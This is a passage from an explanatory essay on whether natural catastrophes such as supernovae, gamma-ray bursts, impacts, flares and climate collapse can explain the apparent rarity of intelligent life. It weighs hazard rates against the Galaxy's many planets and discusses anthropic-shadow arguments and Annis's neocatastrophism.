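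Supernovae have exploded near Earth. Scientists have found iron-60, a radioactive form of iron that supernovae produce, in deep-sea crust, Antarctic snow and samples from the Moon. Some researchers link a marine extinction two to three million years ago to one of these explosions, but life on Earth survived.

*A census of OB stars* also suggests that supernovae could have caused the mass extinctions 445 and 372 million years ago, which coincided with ice ages. Other researchers blame a gamma-ray burst for the earlier extinction. Sandora notes that the survivors of that extinction came from high latitudes, which would fit a burst, but says its cause remains unproven. Lunar soil may preserve evidence that could settle the question.

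To combine independent hazards, we add their rates. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) does this for supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, the Galaxy's central black hole and the cluster of stars in which a planet forms. Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts alone give about one event every 250 million years, so they could account for about two of Earth's five great extinctions.

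### Asteroids and volcanoes

Earth has had five great mass extinctions in the past 540 million years, at about 445, 372, 252, 201 and 66 million years ago, or one every 108 million years on average. Geologists generally agree that an asteroid impact caused the most recent one. Peacock notes that most major and medium-sized extinctions involved climate change, and that massive volcanic eruptions often set it off by releasing greenhouse gases. These eruptions can last hundreds of thousands of years. They also release sulphur, and the warming reduces oxygen in the sea.

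Only a few of the eruptions may have caused great extinctions. Many geologists link the extinctions of 252 and 201 million years ago to volcanism, which would mean an average of one volcanic extinction on this scale every 270 million years.

All of these events left many animals alive. The extinction 445 million years ago killed about 85% of marine species, but Barnes and colleagues report that biodiversity recovered within about ten million years. If each mass extinction sets life back ten million years, one would have to happen about every 7.7 million years to stop nearly all planets from producing intelligence. Mass extinctions on Earth have been 14 times less frequent than that.

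Even if every great extinction had killed all the animals, extinctions would not be enough to explain why intelligent life looks rare. If animals need 600 million years to evolve into a technological species, and something wipes them out every 108 million years on average, ten billion planets would still produce about 1.6 billion such species.

Earth's record may understate the danger, because nobody would be here to study it if a much worse event had happened recently. Other planetary systems may also have more impacts. Ćirković gives the example of Tau Ceti, a nearby star about twice as old as the Sun, whose debris disc may contain ten times as much cometary and asteroidal material as the Solar System's. Only one of Earth's five mass extinctions has an accepted impact cause, so if impacts are ten times as frequent around Tau Ceti, a planet there might have a mass extinction from an impact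 every 54 million years. These extinctions would still need to be seven times as frequent to stop such planets from producing detectable intelligent life.

Volcanism is harder to compare. Nobody has measured how often other rocky planets have eruptions large enough to cause mass extinctions, and a planet's size and composition probably affect the rate.

### Stellar flares

Stars can damage the atmospheres of their own planets. Flares, which are sudden releases of magnetic energy, send out X-rays, ultraviolet light and often fast particles, and can damage a planet's ozone layer. Active stars also emit high-energy radiation between flares, which heats the upper atmosphere until some of it escapes into space. The danger is greatest around red dwarfs, because they stay active longer and their habitable planets orbit very close.

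Barnes and colleagues cite a calculation of how much high-energy radiation it takes to remove Earth's atmosphere and ocean. Young red dwarfs emit about a thousandth of their light as such radiation. By this calculation, a planet that received as much light from a young red dwarf as Earth gets from the Sun could lose an atmosphere like ours in about 600,000 years and an ocean like ours in about 150 million. The real losses could be much smaller, because volcanoes can replace lost gas and because the calculation assumes that a tenth of the energy goes into driving gas away, when the true share may be lower.

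If red dwarfs strip their planets this way, those planets become uninhabitable early on, which reduces the number of sites for life. But the Galaxy would still have between 2 and 18 billion habitable-zone planets around Sun-like stars. Flares could therefore help explain why we do not orbit a red dwarf, but not why we see no signs of intelligent life elsewhere in the Galaxy. Nobody has measured how often flares cause extinctions on planets around Sun-like stars. Piran and Jimenez mention evidence that solar flares can be stronger than astronomers previously thought.

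### When the climate runs away

Sloan and colleagues considered only direct sterilisation, but they acknowledge that a smaller event could set off a runaway greenhouse effect. If an impact evaporated part of the ocean, the water vapour would trap heat and evaporate more water. They estimate that this could lower the energy needed to sterilise a planet by a factor of about 100, although they still expect such an event to be very rare. On that estimate, an asteroid about 25 kilometres across might be enough, which is not much larger than the one that killed the dinosaurs.

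A planet may lose its habitable climate even without an asteroid impact. The Sun has brightened by about 30% over Earth's history, which would have made Earth too hot for life if nothing had compensated. A cooling planet can also grow more ice, which reflects sunlight and cools the planet further. Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, notes that Earth could freeze over in as little as a million years.

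Chopra and Lineweaver (2016), in *The Case for a Gaian Bottleneck*, argue that extinction is the usual fate of life on a planet, "the cosmic default". Their idea builds on the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life and its environment form a self-regulating system. Living things affect how much greenhouse gas the air contains and how much sunlight the surface reflects. Chopra and Lineweaver think life rarely evolves quickly enough to keep these within safe limits. *Other Earths, Gaian bottlenecks and Darwinized Gaias* (2025) applies the idea to the tens of billions of wet, rocky planets that may exist in the Galaxy.

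The bottleneck is a single early obstacle, not a steady hazard. To explain the silence by itself, it would have to eliminate all but about one in ten billion living planets. Chopra and Lineweaver's argument doesn't establish a fraction nearly that small. If one living planet in a thousand got through, the Galaxy would still have ten million with a stable climate. Peacock doubts that the bottleneck could be so universal, because Earth got through it and is unlikely to be unique. But Earth's survival is weak evidence, since we could only have evolved on a planet that got through.

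It is also unclear how much regulation depends on life. Geologists think rock weathering acts as a thermostat even on a lifeless planet. Weathering removes carbon dioxide from the air faster when the climate is warm and wet, and volcanoes replace it when the climate is cold. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* describes several feedbacks that stabilise oxygen, greenhouse gases and nutrients on Earth, but notes that critics see them as mere by-products of life.

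*A Gaian Habitable Zone* (2023) describes a model in which climates sometimes jump suddenly between stable states, but life on average still tends to maintain or improve the conditions it needs. If real biospheres behave like this, their risk of being destroyed or set back should fall as they age, and those that survive their early stages would be fairly safe.

Earth's history also shows that life can survive a climate disaster. Ice covered most of the planet at least twice between about 720 and 635 million years ago, and large animals appeared not long afterwards.

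### Tyrrell's 100,000 planets

Tyrrell tested how much Earth's long habitability depended on luck. His program created 100,000 planets and gave each a random set of climate feedbacks, some of which counteracted temperature changes and some of which amplified them. He simulated each planet 100 times, for three billion years per run, with random disturbances of different sizes. A run failed if the temperature left the habitable range.

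The University of Southampton's press release about the study, *Chance played a major role in keeping Earth fit for life* (2020), reports that about 8,700 of the 100,000 simulated planets, or 9%, stayed habitable in at least one of their 100 runs. About 8,000 of those did so in fewer than half of their runs, and about 4,500 in fewer than ten. These counts imply that planets stayed habitable in between 1% and 3% of all ten million runs.

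According to the geoscience magazine Eos, a planet that stayed habitable in one of Tyrrell's simulation runs had a 39% chance of doing so again. That chance would have been the average 1–3% if only luck mattered and 100% if only the planet's feedbacks mattered, so both mattered. Tyrrell concluded that Earth was far from certain to stay habitable when it first formed.

The result implies that the average planet is unlikely to stay habitable, but this doesn't explain why intelligent life looks rare. If 1–3% of ten billion planets stay habitable for three billion years, the Galaxy has about 100 to 300 million of them. If planets failed at a constant rate, a terminal climate disaster would strike each one every 600 to 840 million years on average, which is six to eight times too rare for the argument. Even if the climate removed 98.5% of the planets, other catastrophes that killed all life would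 still have to strike each remaining planet about every 114 million years, instead of every 95 million.

Tyrrell's percentages also depend on his choice to draw the feedbacks at random instead of deriving them from the physics of real planets. If weathering stabilizes the climate on most rocky planets, many more than 3% would stay habitable. If it fails to do so on most planets, perhaps because they have too little land or volcanic activity, the share could be even lower. The simulation shows that both luck and feedbacks can affect whether a planet stays habitable, but it doesn't measure how often real planets do.

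### Measured and required rates

The table compares the estimated rates with those that would leave one success among ten billion planets. The comparison assumes that events that kill all life or make a planet uninhabitable must be frequent enough to interrupt 2.5 billion years of evolution, and that life takes ten million years to recover from a mass extinction.

| Event | Effect | Estimated interval | Interval needed | Too rare by a factor of |
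|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid, supernova or burst that sterilises the planet | all life dies | at least 50 trillion years | 95 million years | 500,000 |
| Passing star | planet becomes uninhabitable | at least 10 trillion years | 109 million years | 90,000 |
| Loss of a stable climate, in Tyrrell's simulation | planet becomes uninhabitable | 600–840 million years | 109 million years | 6–8 |
| Gamma-ray burst above 100 kJ/m² | mass extinction | about 570 million years | 7.7 million years | 75 |
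| Supernova within 65 light years | mass extinction | 400–500 million years | 7.7 million years | 50–65 |
| Earth's great extinctions, all causes | mass extinction | 108 million years | 7.7 million years | 14 |

The argument clearly fails for astrophysical hazards that kill everything, because their estimated rates are too low by a factor of at least tens of thousands. Estimates for milder events are much closer to the required rates, but still too low. Even a sixfold shortfall matters, because in Tyrrell's simulation it leaves 100 million or more surviving planets instead of one.

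A burst that destroyed the ozone layer might kill all complex life on a planet with a small ocean, or on one where complex life lives only on land. In that case, bursts would need to occur about every 21 million years instead of every 7.7 million, but they would still be about 27 times too rare.

Nobody has measured how often impacts and volcanic eruptions cause extinctions in other planetary systems, how flares affect life on planets around other stars, or how many young biospheres survive changes in their climate. The survival of young biospheres matters most, because Chopra and Lineweaver's bottleneck is the only natural hazard considered here that might stop life from developing further on nearly all living planets. Astronomers could test it by looking for water and signs of life on rocky planets of different ages. But if they studied 100 old planets and found life on none, they could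 conclude only that fewer than about 3% of such planets still have life, which could leave as many as 300 million living planets in the Galaxy.

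## Can survivors read the hazard rate from their own past?

The rate of mass extinctions comes from Earth's own rocks, and a defender of the high-hazard argument can object that this record is biased, because observers evolve only where nothing has wiped out their ancestors. Suppose events that kill all animals strike each planet about once every 21 million years on average. Hardly any planet would go 600 million years without one, but every planet with people on it would have done so. Those people would find no such event in their rocks and conclude that the Galaxy is safe.

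Ćirković raised this problem in 2007, and Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom developed it in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). They use "anthropic shadow" to mean the disasters we could never find in our past because they would have prevented us from existing.

### A record with the worst cases missing

Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe in one past period. It strikes with probability P, and humans survive it with probability Q. The planets that still have people are those it missed, a share 1 − P, and those it hit without killing everyone, a share PQ. The chance that survivors find the catastrophe in their past is therefore

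PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This is never more than P. The true probability exceeds the one that survivors would infer by a factor of

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

In their example, an eruption as large as Toba's has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption, and only 50 of the other 500 still have people. Eruptions have therefore occurred on 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or one in 11. Survivors who estimated the risk from that frequency would get about 9%, but the actual risk is 50%, or 5.5 times as high.

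The gap widens as the event becomes deadlier. For rare events, η is close to 1/Q, so it is about ten if one population in ten survives and about 1,000 if one in 1,000 does. Survivors' records never include an event that kills everyone. Timing matters too, because life has had longer to recover from an older disaster. Ćirković and colleagues point out that we could never find traces of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit Earth in the past 540 million years.

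The bias can also make catastrophes look more common than they are. If the asteroid of 66 million years ago had been much smaller, dinosaurs might still be dominant, and if it had been much larger, it might have killed our ancestors too. Ćirković notes that any observers will find that past catastrophes cleared enough room for their own lineage, even if such catastrophes are rarer on most planets. Earth could therefore have had more or fewer mass extinctions than a typical planet.

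The problem affects only hazards that could have killed our ancestors and that we know mainly from Earth's record. Astronomers estimate the rates of supernovae and gamma-ray bursts partly from other galaxies, and they can count nearby asteroids directly. The Moon keeps its craters far longer than Earth does, although most of the large ones date from an unusual period about four billion years ago. The rate of large volcanic eruptions is harder to check using evidence from beyond Earth, and the rates of unknown hazards are the hardest to check.

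### The date of Earth's formation

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that even if something sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, we would still find ourselves in a region it had missed. They therefore looked for evidence that our survival doesn't bias.

One solution is to look at objects whose destruction would not have harmed us. All the planets from Mercury to Neptune still exist after 4.6 billion years, and many stars are more than ten billion years old. This limits how often any process can destroy planets or stars one at a time, such as by collapsing them into black holes.

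Our survival so far doesn't limit the possible rate of vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the lowest-energy state of empty space. A bubble of the new state would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so nobody could see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom instead estimated an upper limit on the rate from the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

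Suppose that such events destroy any given region of space at a constant rate of 1/τ. A planet forms at time tₚ, and observers need a further time tₒ to evolve on it. The chance that the region lasts long enough is

exp(−(tₚ + tₒ)/τ) = exp(−tₚ/τ) × exp(−tₒ/τ)

The second factor is the same for early and late planets, so we don't need to know how long observers take to evolve. The first factor makes late planets less likely to have observers. If τ is one billion years, a planet that formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang is only a sixtieth as likely to last until observers evolve as one that formed at five billion years. Most observers would then live on planets much older than ours.

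Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with a simulated history of planet formation and calculated how often observers would find themselves on a planet that formed as late as Earth. They concluded that τ is more than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, 1.6 billion at 99% and 1.1 billion at 99.9%.

Tegmark and Bostrom's limit rules out vacuum decay and similar events as the cause of the silence, but not the ordinary resets on which the argument from high hazard mostly relies. That argument needs a terminal catastrophe about every 109 million years, which is more often than the limit allows for the dangers it covers. We can learn about a danger from a planet's formation date only if the danger existed before the planet did. Vacuum decay could destroy a region of space at any time since the Big Bang, so a late planet has escaped more danger than an early one. An asteroid or an eruption can harm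 a planet only after it forms, so a late planet has escaped no more danger than an early one had at the same age. The limit also leaves out disasters that do not sterilise a planet permanently.

### The age of our species

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked how high the natural risk of human extinction could be, given how long we have lasted. They assumed the yearly risk is constant, in which case a high risk makes long survival very unlikely. The table shows the yearly risks at which our survival would be ten times, or a million times, less likely than with almost no risk.

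| Start of the record | Years survived | Ten times less likely | A million times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

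These limits cover all natural causes together, including ones that nobody has thought of, provided that the risk has not risen during human history.

To test for the anthropic shadow, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues supposed that early humans had to pass a further step, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the shadow is slight. No matter how slow the step is on average, the one-in-14,000 limit loosens only to about one in 12,000, and the one-in-87,000 limit to about one in 53,000.

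The shadow stays small because a high risk of extinction favours species that take the step early. Suppose that, on average, humans die out after 1,000 years and science takes a million years to develop. The few populations that survive to do science will usually have developed it within the first thousand years or so, so they will have a short history. Our history is at least 200,000 years long, which is evidence against a risk that high.

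The limits fail only if science always needs a long and nearly fixed time to develop. If it always takes 200,000 years, every species that develops it will find a survival record that long, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a fixed time is implausible. With one extinction per 10,000 years on average, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is exp(−20), or about one in 500 million. They doubt that the chance of science starting unusually early could be that low. Some African communities showed modern behaviour, such as advanced tools and artwork, as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before it became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

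They also compared the limits with evidence that depends less on our own survival. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species has at most about a one-in-560,000 chance of dying out in a given year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. If the Toba eruption had nearly wiped us out, other species should show signs of it, but most great apes show no fall in numbers at that time. People in South Africa also thrived before and after the eruption.

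The same reasoning applies to whole planets, where it is a better defense of the argument for high hazard. In the earlier example with five memoryless steps, the rare successful lineage is only about 4.5 million years old. Life on Earth is about a thousand times older, so we are not survivors of that kind. But if intelligence takes a long minimum time to evolve, every successful lineage is old. It is much easier to believe that animals need hundreds of millions of years to produce a technological species than that science needs almost exactly 200,000 years.

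Even then, survivors are guaranteed a catastrophe-free past only as long as the minimum time evolution needs. Suppose animals needed at least 500 million years, and then one more unlikely event had to happen. With a catastrophe every 21 million years on average, only about one successful lineage in 120 would have taken 600 million years or more. If five such events had to happen instead of one, nearly half would have. So Earth's record tests the argument, but only weakly until we know how quickly evolution could have gone.

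### Thomas's objection

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the shadow is an error. He accepts that survivors of a given risk tend to have calmer records than the risk would suggest. But their survival is also evidence of a lower risk, because survival is more likely when the risk is low. The two effects cancel, so survivors can estimate the risk directly from the frequency of catastrophes in their record.

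To check this with numbers, suppose people have lived through 11 periods and found one eruption, and each eruption has a one in ten chance of leaving survivors. The table compares two possible risks.

| | Risk of 1 in 2 per period | Risk of 1 in 11 per period |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance that survivors find one eruption | 39% | 9.9% |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

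In the second row the higher risk fits about four times as well, which is the bias Ćirković and colleagues describe. But the first row favours the lower risk by about 280 to one. Together the rows favour the lower risk by 72 to one, the same ratio as if eruptions had been harmless.

The result holds for any number of periods. Ćirković and colleagues themselves give a formula for N periods, in each of which a disaster strikes with probability α and kills everyone with probability β. The chance that observers survive and find k disasters is proportional to

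αᵏ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × (1 − β)ᵏ

Only the last factor involves the danger of dying, and it doesn't contain α. The record therefore fits best when α equals k/N, the observed frequency, however deadly the disasters are.

Thomas also asks whether it matters that we could not have observed our own extinction. He imagines a Martian who studies Earth and would have existed whatever happened here. She can count Earth's long survival as evidence of low risk. A human who knows the same facts about Earth has the same evidence, so the two should reach the same estimate of the risk.

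Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had already made much the same argument using a game of Russian roulette. You pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger, survive, and have to play again. Your survival is evidence that you have the safer gun, so you have reason to keep it. Players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about one in 1,000 for players who switch.

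If Thomas is right, the earlier methods were too cautious. Counting all 13.7 billion years that our region of space has survived raises Tegmark and Bostrom's 95% limit from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues did not need to correct for bias either, and their original limits hold even if science takes a fixed time.

### One planet or ten billion

Thomas's main example has one planet at risk, whereas the argument from high hazard involves billions of planets. Imagine a quiet Galaxy, in which nothing ever kills all the animals on a planet, and a violent one, in which such events strike each of ten billion sites every 21 million years. A planet chosen in advance is more than a trillion times as likely to have 600 million calm years in the quiet Galaxy, so if we treat Earth as such a planet, our calm past is very strong evidence against the violent Galaxy. But the chance that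 at least one planet somewhere produces intelligent life is about 100% in the quiet Galaxy and 63% in the violent one, so if we compare those chances instead, our calm past is hardly evidence against the violent Galaxy.

Thomas's Martian supports the first comparison because she would have watched the same planet whatever happened to it. Nobody chose Earth in that way, and a similar doubt weakened Whitmire's argument about the origin of life. Thomas would answer that we know this planet survived, and that how we learned this makes no difference.

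Rose (2024) opened a discussion of this point in a forum post named after the paper *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. One participant, Lukas Finnveden, worked through a case with two periods, in which the risk of extinction after the first is equally likely to be one in two or one in ten. With one planet, people in the second period should give the higher risk a probability of 36%. With two planets, the answer is still 36% under the self-indication assumption, but it rises to 38.5% under the self-sampling assumption, which means reasoning as if one were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist. A small shadow therefore remains under self-sampling. Crisford found that a full shadow appears only if there are many inhabited planets and we compare ourselves solely with observers at the same point in their planet's history, a restriction Crisford considers arbitrary.

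The restriction looks arbitrary for human history, because people were alive throughout it, but much more natural for the 600 million years before us. Earth had no observers then, and if intelligence always takes that long to evolve, neither did any other planet at that stage. Every observer in a violent Galaxy would find a calm past, so under the self-sampling assumption our own calm past would be little evidence about the risk. The self-indication assumption leads to the opposite conclusion, because a quiet Galaxy would contain vastly more observers. Anyone who uses the shadow to defend the argument from high hazard therefore also has to defend a rule for how to treat one's own existence as evidence.

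Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends the anthropic shadow in two ways. First, he argues that earlier humans do not count as observers because nobody could study these risks until about 50 years ago. That would extend the shadow over human history too, but it makes the group of observers even narrower. Second, he argues that the self-indication assumption can favour safer planets only if they exist, and every habitable planet may face some minimum risk. That is possible, but it gives no reason to think the minimum is high.

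Turchin also cites physical evidence that we have been lucky. Waltham modelled other planetary systems and found that the slow cycles in Earth's orbit and tilt, which affect the climate, are unusually gentle. He put the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in 100,000 and suggested that observers tend to evolve where such cycles are slow. Comparing Earth with other planets instead of with its own past avoids the dispute about survivors.

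### Hazards without a long record

Our past can put an upper limit on a hazard's rate only if our ancestors faced that hazard too. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make no claim about nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or human-caused climate change, though they suspect that such risks exceed the natural ones. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. At those odds, if one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least one in 3,000. That is more than four times the researchers' loosest upper limit on the yearly risk from all natural causes.

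Some modern hazards have natural counterparts, which makes it easier to put an upper limit on their risk. Some physicists have worried that particle accelerators could set off vacuum decay, but cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature. Tegmark and Bostrom cite a safety report on a collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which suggests that natural collisions would trigger such a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. If that is right, and natural disasters of this kind happen at most once per billion years, the risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion per year. Natural diseases are an intermediate case, because air travel can spread them further than before. Modern conditions would need to have made natural disease at least 14 times more dangerous for it to have more than a one-in-1,000 chance of ending humanity each year.

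For hazards with no counterpart in nature, our only track record is the years since we invented them. Taylor (2023), in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, considers what surviving the Cold War can teach us. Suppose that beforehand a 99% and a 10% chance of the Cold War causing extinction were equally likely. Having survived, we should favour the lower figure by 90 to one, under both the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions. But surviving one conflict hardly helps to tell a 10% risk from a 1% risk, since survival was likely either way.

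Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. Surviving that long rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about one in 35, by the same standard that gave a limit of one in 87,000 for natural causes. If civilisations with such weapons lasted 1,000 years on average, 92% of them would get through their first 80 years, so our survival so far hardly helps us tell whether they last 1,000 years or a billion on average.

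## Did galaxy-wide catastrophes hold intelligence back until now?

The hazards that astronomers and geologists have measured are too rare to offset ten billion chances, at least if they strike planets separately and have always struck at today's rates. Neocatastrophism assumes neither. It proposes that catastrophes hitting the whole Galaxy at once held back complex life until their rate fell, so intelligent life looks rare because it is only now starting to appear.

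### Annis's gamma-ray bursts

Annis, in *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence* (1999), gave the idea its modern form. He began with the roughly 300 gamma-ray bursts that astronomers see each year. Divided among about a billion galaxies, that makes one burst per galaxy every three million years or so. But stars formed fastest about ten billion years ago, and bursts probably come from the remains of stars, so Annis assumed that the rate has fallen exponentially:

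ν(t) = ν₀ × exp(−t/tγ)

Here ν₀ is the starting rate, t is the time since the universe began, and tγ is the time the rate takes to fall to 37% of its earlier value. Annis set tγ at 2.5 billion years and the age of the universe at 15 billion. If the average over those 15 billion years is one burst per three million years, today's rate is about one per 220 million years.

Annis then assumed that every burst kills the land animals throughout its galaxy. For a few seconds, a burst at the centre of our Galaxy would hit Earth with about a tenth of the power we receive from the Sun. The air would stop the gamma rays, but he cites an estimate that losing half the ozone would let through 50 times as much of the most harmful ultraviolet light. He did not show that this would be deadly everywhere.

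Because life in the sea survives in this model, Annis needed to estimate only how long land animals take to evolve intelligence. Fish have had 500 million years and dinosaurs had 200 million, and neither produced a civilisation. Birds and mammals have about ten times the brain mass of fish and reptiles of the same weight, and Annis thought evolution needed about 200 million years on land to produce such animals. Mammals then took roughly another 100 million years to produce humans. He used 200 million years as a round figure for the whole process.

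That is close to the present interval between bursts, and Annis concluded that the Galaxy is going through a "phase transition", like water that freezes once the temperature falls far enough. When bursts came every few million years, no planet had time to produce intelligence, but now many do, so species all over the Galaxy should be starting to look into space at about the same time. No civilisation has yet had the 100 million years or so it needs to settle the Galaxy, but Annis expects the Galaxy to be full in another 100 million years.

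### Why the hazard must be shared and falling

Catastrophes that strike every planet at once are much more likely to leave a galaxy without a technological species than catastrophes that strike planets separately. Suppose that animals need 600 million years without a catastrophe to produce a technological species. If a catastrophe strikes each planet separately every 143 million years on average, ten billion planets that stay habitable for five billion years still produce nearly five billion technological species, because the quiet periods fall at different times on different planets. If the catastrophes strike every planet at the same moments, all the planets share the same quiet periods. At the same rate, ten billion years would contain one quiet period of 600 million years on average, and there is about a one-in-three chance that they would contain none. Separate catastrophes would have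 to strike each planet every 21 million years on average to be as likely to leave the Galaxy without a technological species.

When catastrophes strike a whole galaxy at once, rather than each planet separately, civilisations tend to arise together, so a galaxy has either none or a great many. The average number is no lower. This bunching is why the model predicts many civilisations emerging now.

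The present is special in this explanation because the rate of catastrophes has declined. If the rate were constant, a long quiet period would be as likely to have begun eight billion years ago as recently, and it would be a coincidence for us to live during the first one. The rate must also have fallen far enough for us to exist. In *Cosmic Irony*, Ćirković cites Norris's warning that an explanation of this kind must not "overkill".

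Ćirković adds a selection effect to explain why we live during such a brief transition. Humans could not have evolved before it, because bursts would have stopped them, or long after it, because older civilisations would already have taken over the planets. He compares humans evolving that late to finding an unknown Stone Age tribe in present-day Europe.

### The case against Carter

Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević (2009) used the model in *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* to argue against Carter, who had inferred from the date of our arrival that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. Carter had ruled out quick evolution because he could think of nothing that would have delayed us. Repeated resets could have done that, in which case our date of arrival depends on when the resets became rare and is little evidence of how long evolution needs.

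They also reject the idea, which they find in Barrow and Tipler's version of the argument, that intelligence becomes steadily more probable with time. They point out that nobody would say this about a spiral shell with a particular pitch angle. They claim only that Carter's argument gives no good reason to doubt that other civilisations exist, not to have shown that they do.

Gamma-ray bursts are their main example, but the argument works for any hazard that affected a large part of the Galaxy and declined as the Galaxy aged. They also list climate changes as the Sun crosses the Galaxy's spiral arms, showers of comets dislodged by the Galaxy's tides, and bursts of neutrinos. The rates of all such hazards add up.

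A simulation of a falling hazard followed a million planets of the same age, with tγ set at five billion years. The program assigned each planet a random time for intelligence to develop, from 100 million to 10¹⁶ years, with equal weight on each order of magnitude. Each burst then reset each planet's clock to zero with probability Q. The number of planets that had produced intelligence rose smoothly when Q was small, but when Q was close to one it rose in steps separated by flat stretches of about a billion years, because the bursts restarted nearly all the clocks together.

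Vukotić and Ćirković (2007), in *On the Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology*, had already found such steps at Q = 0.99, using a published estimate of planets' ages. They concluded that the histories of different planets are not independent, although Carter's argument requires them to be. Ćirković and Vukotić (2008), in *Astrobiological Phase Transition*, claimed that the model removes the Fermi paradox. In their version, with a billion stars and a high Q, hardly any planet took much longer than Earth to produce intelligence.

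That result does not remove the paradox, because it counts time from each planet's formation. Half of all Earth-like planets are at least about 1.8 billion years older than Earth. If one of those took as long as Earth did to produce a civilisation, that civilisation would be at least that much older than ours. The steps have a similar problem. The height of each flat stretch is the number of planets that have already succeeded, so a second step a billion years after the first means that some civilisations are a billion years older than others. Synchronised groups explain the silence only if we belong to the first group.

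The grouping also requires Q to be extremely close to one. If three bursts strike in 200 million years and each misses 1% of planets, one planet in a million escapes all three, or 10,000 out of ten billion. Ćirković and colleagues rely on a calculation by Scalo and Wheeler in which a burst is deadly to complex cells up to about 46,000 light years away, which would cover most of the Galaxy. Ćirković and Vukotić acknowledge that another study found much smaller deadly zones.

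### When survivors should arrive

The date of our arrival can also test a hazard directly. Start with terminal catastrophes, which strike at a constant rate h and leave no second attempt, and suppose that intelligence needs n hard steps. Without catastrophes, every ordered set of dates for the steps is equally likely. The chance that the last step falls near time t is therefore proportional to the number of ways to fit the other n − 1 steps in before it, which grows as tⁿ⁻¹. The planet must also survive until t, which has a chance of exp(−ht). Among planets that succeed, the arrival time therefore has a density proportional to

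tⁿ⁻¹ × exp(−ht)

The first factor favours late dates and the second favours early ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives the most likely date:

t = (n − 1) / h

The table is for five hard steps and a planet that stays habitable for 5.5 billion years. With ten terminal catastrophes per billion years, the most likely time for intelligence to appear is after 0.4 billion years, but on Earth it took 4.5 billion.

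| Average interval between terminal catastrophes | Most likely arrival (billion years) | Successful planets that take at least 4.5 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophes | 5.5 | 63% |
| 1 billion years | 4.0 | 27% |
| 500 million years | 2.0 | 4% |
| 200 million years | 0.8 | 1 in 470,000 |
| 100 million years | 0.4 | 1 in 190 trillion |

For ten billion planets with a fixed evolution time of 2.5 billion years, the high-hazard argument required a terminal catastrophe about every 109 million years. If evolution instead consists of hard steps with no minimum duration, our late arrival practically rules out a rate that high. Easier steps make the problem worse, because if each step happens at rate λ, h in the formula becomes h + λ and successful planets finish even sooner.

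The test fails if evolution needs at least some long time m. The peak then moves to m + (n − 1)/h, so if m is 4.1 billion years, a rate of ten catastrophes per billion years would match Earth's date exactly.

The memoryless version fails even if catastrophes become rarer over time. A planet's chance of having survived so far can never rise, so terminal catastrophes always shift arrivals towards earlier dates. Neocatastrophism therefore needs resets, which let a planet that fails early succeed later, when the hazard is lower.

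### A chain of steps and setbacks

In 2022, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall used a Markov chain to work out how resets affect the timing. A Markov chain jumps at random between states, and its next jump depends only on its present state. State 0 is a planet before any transitions, and state n is a planet with intelligence. Life moves up one state at rate λ, and catastrophes send it back to an earlier state at rate μ.

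Observers see only the histories that succeed, so they calculated the chance that a planet was in state i at time t, given that it reached state n before the end of its habitable lifetime L. That chance is

[chance of going from 0 to i in time t] × [chance of going from i to n in time L − t] / [chance of going from 0 to n in time L]

The first factor gives more weight to states that are easy to reach by time t, and the second to states that leave enough time to finish.

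In their basic runs, each step takes 1,000 habitable lifetimes on average. Without catastrophes, the steps spread out evenly, as in Carter's model. They then assumed that intelligence needs six steps and that catastrophes can undo the first two, which might happen if early life is fragile. They tried 5, 20 and 100 catastrophes per habitable lifetime, or one every 1.1 billion, 275 million and 55 million years if the lifetime is 5.5 billion years. At the highest rate, the two vulnerable steps happened almost together at the start and the other four spread out evenly afterwards, so the history looked as if it had only four hard steps.

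This is because a vulnerable step has to happen before the next catastrophe, as well as before the end of the planet. Suppose life needs two steps before it can survive an impact, and impacts come every 55 million years. On nearly every planet where life completes both steps, it does so in a single short gap between impacts, even if each step would take trillions of years on average.

Catastrophes could change the estimated number of hard steps. Watson had argued that several early transitions, such as the origin of replicating molecules and of the genetic code, came too close together for more than one of them to be hard. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall showed that all of them could be hard if early life had to complete them before it could survive catastrophes.

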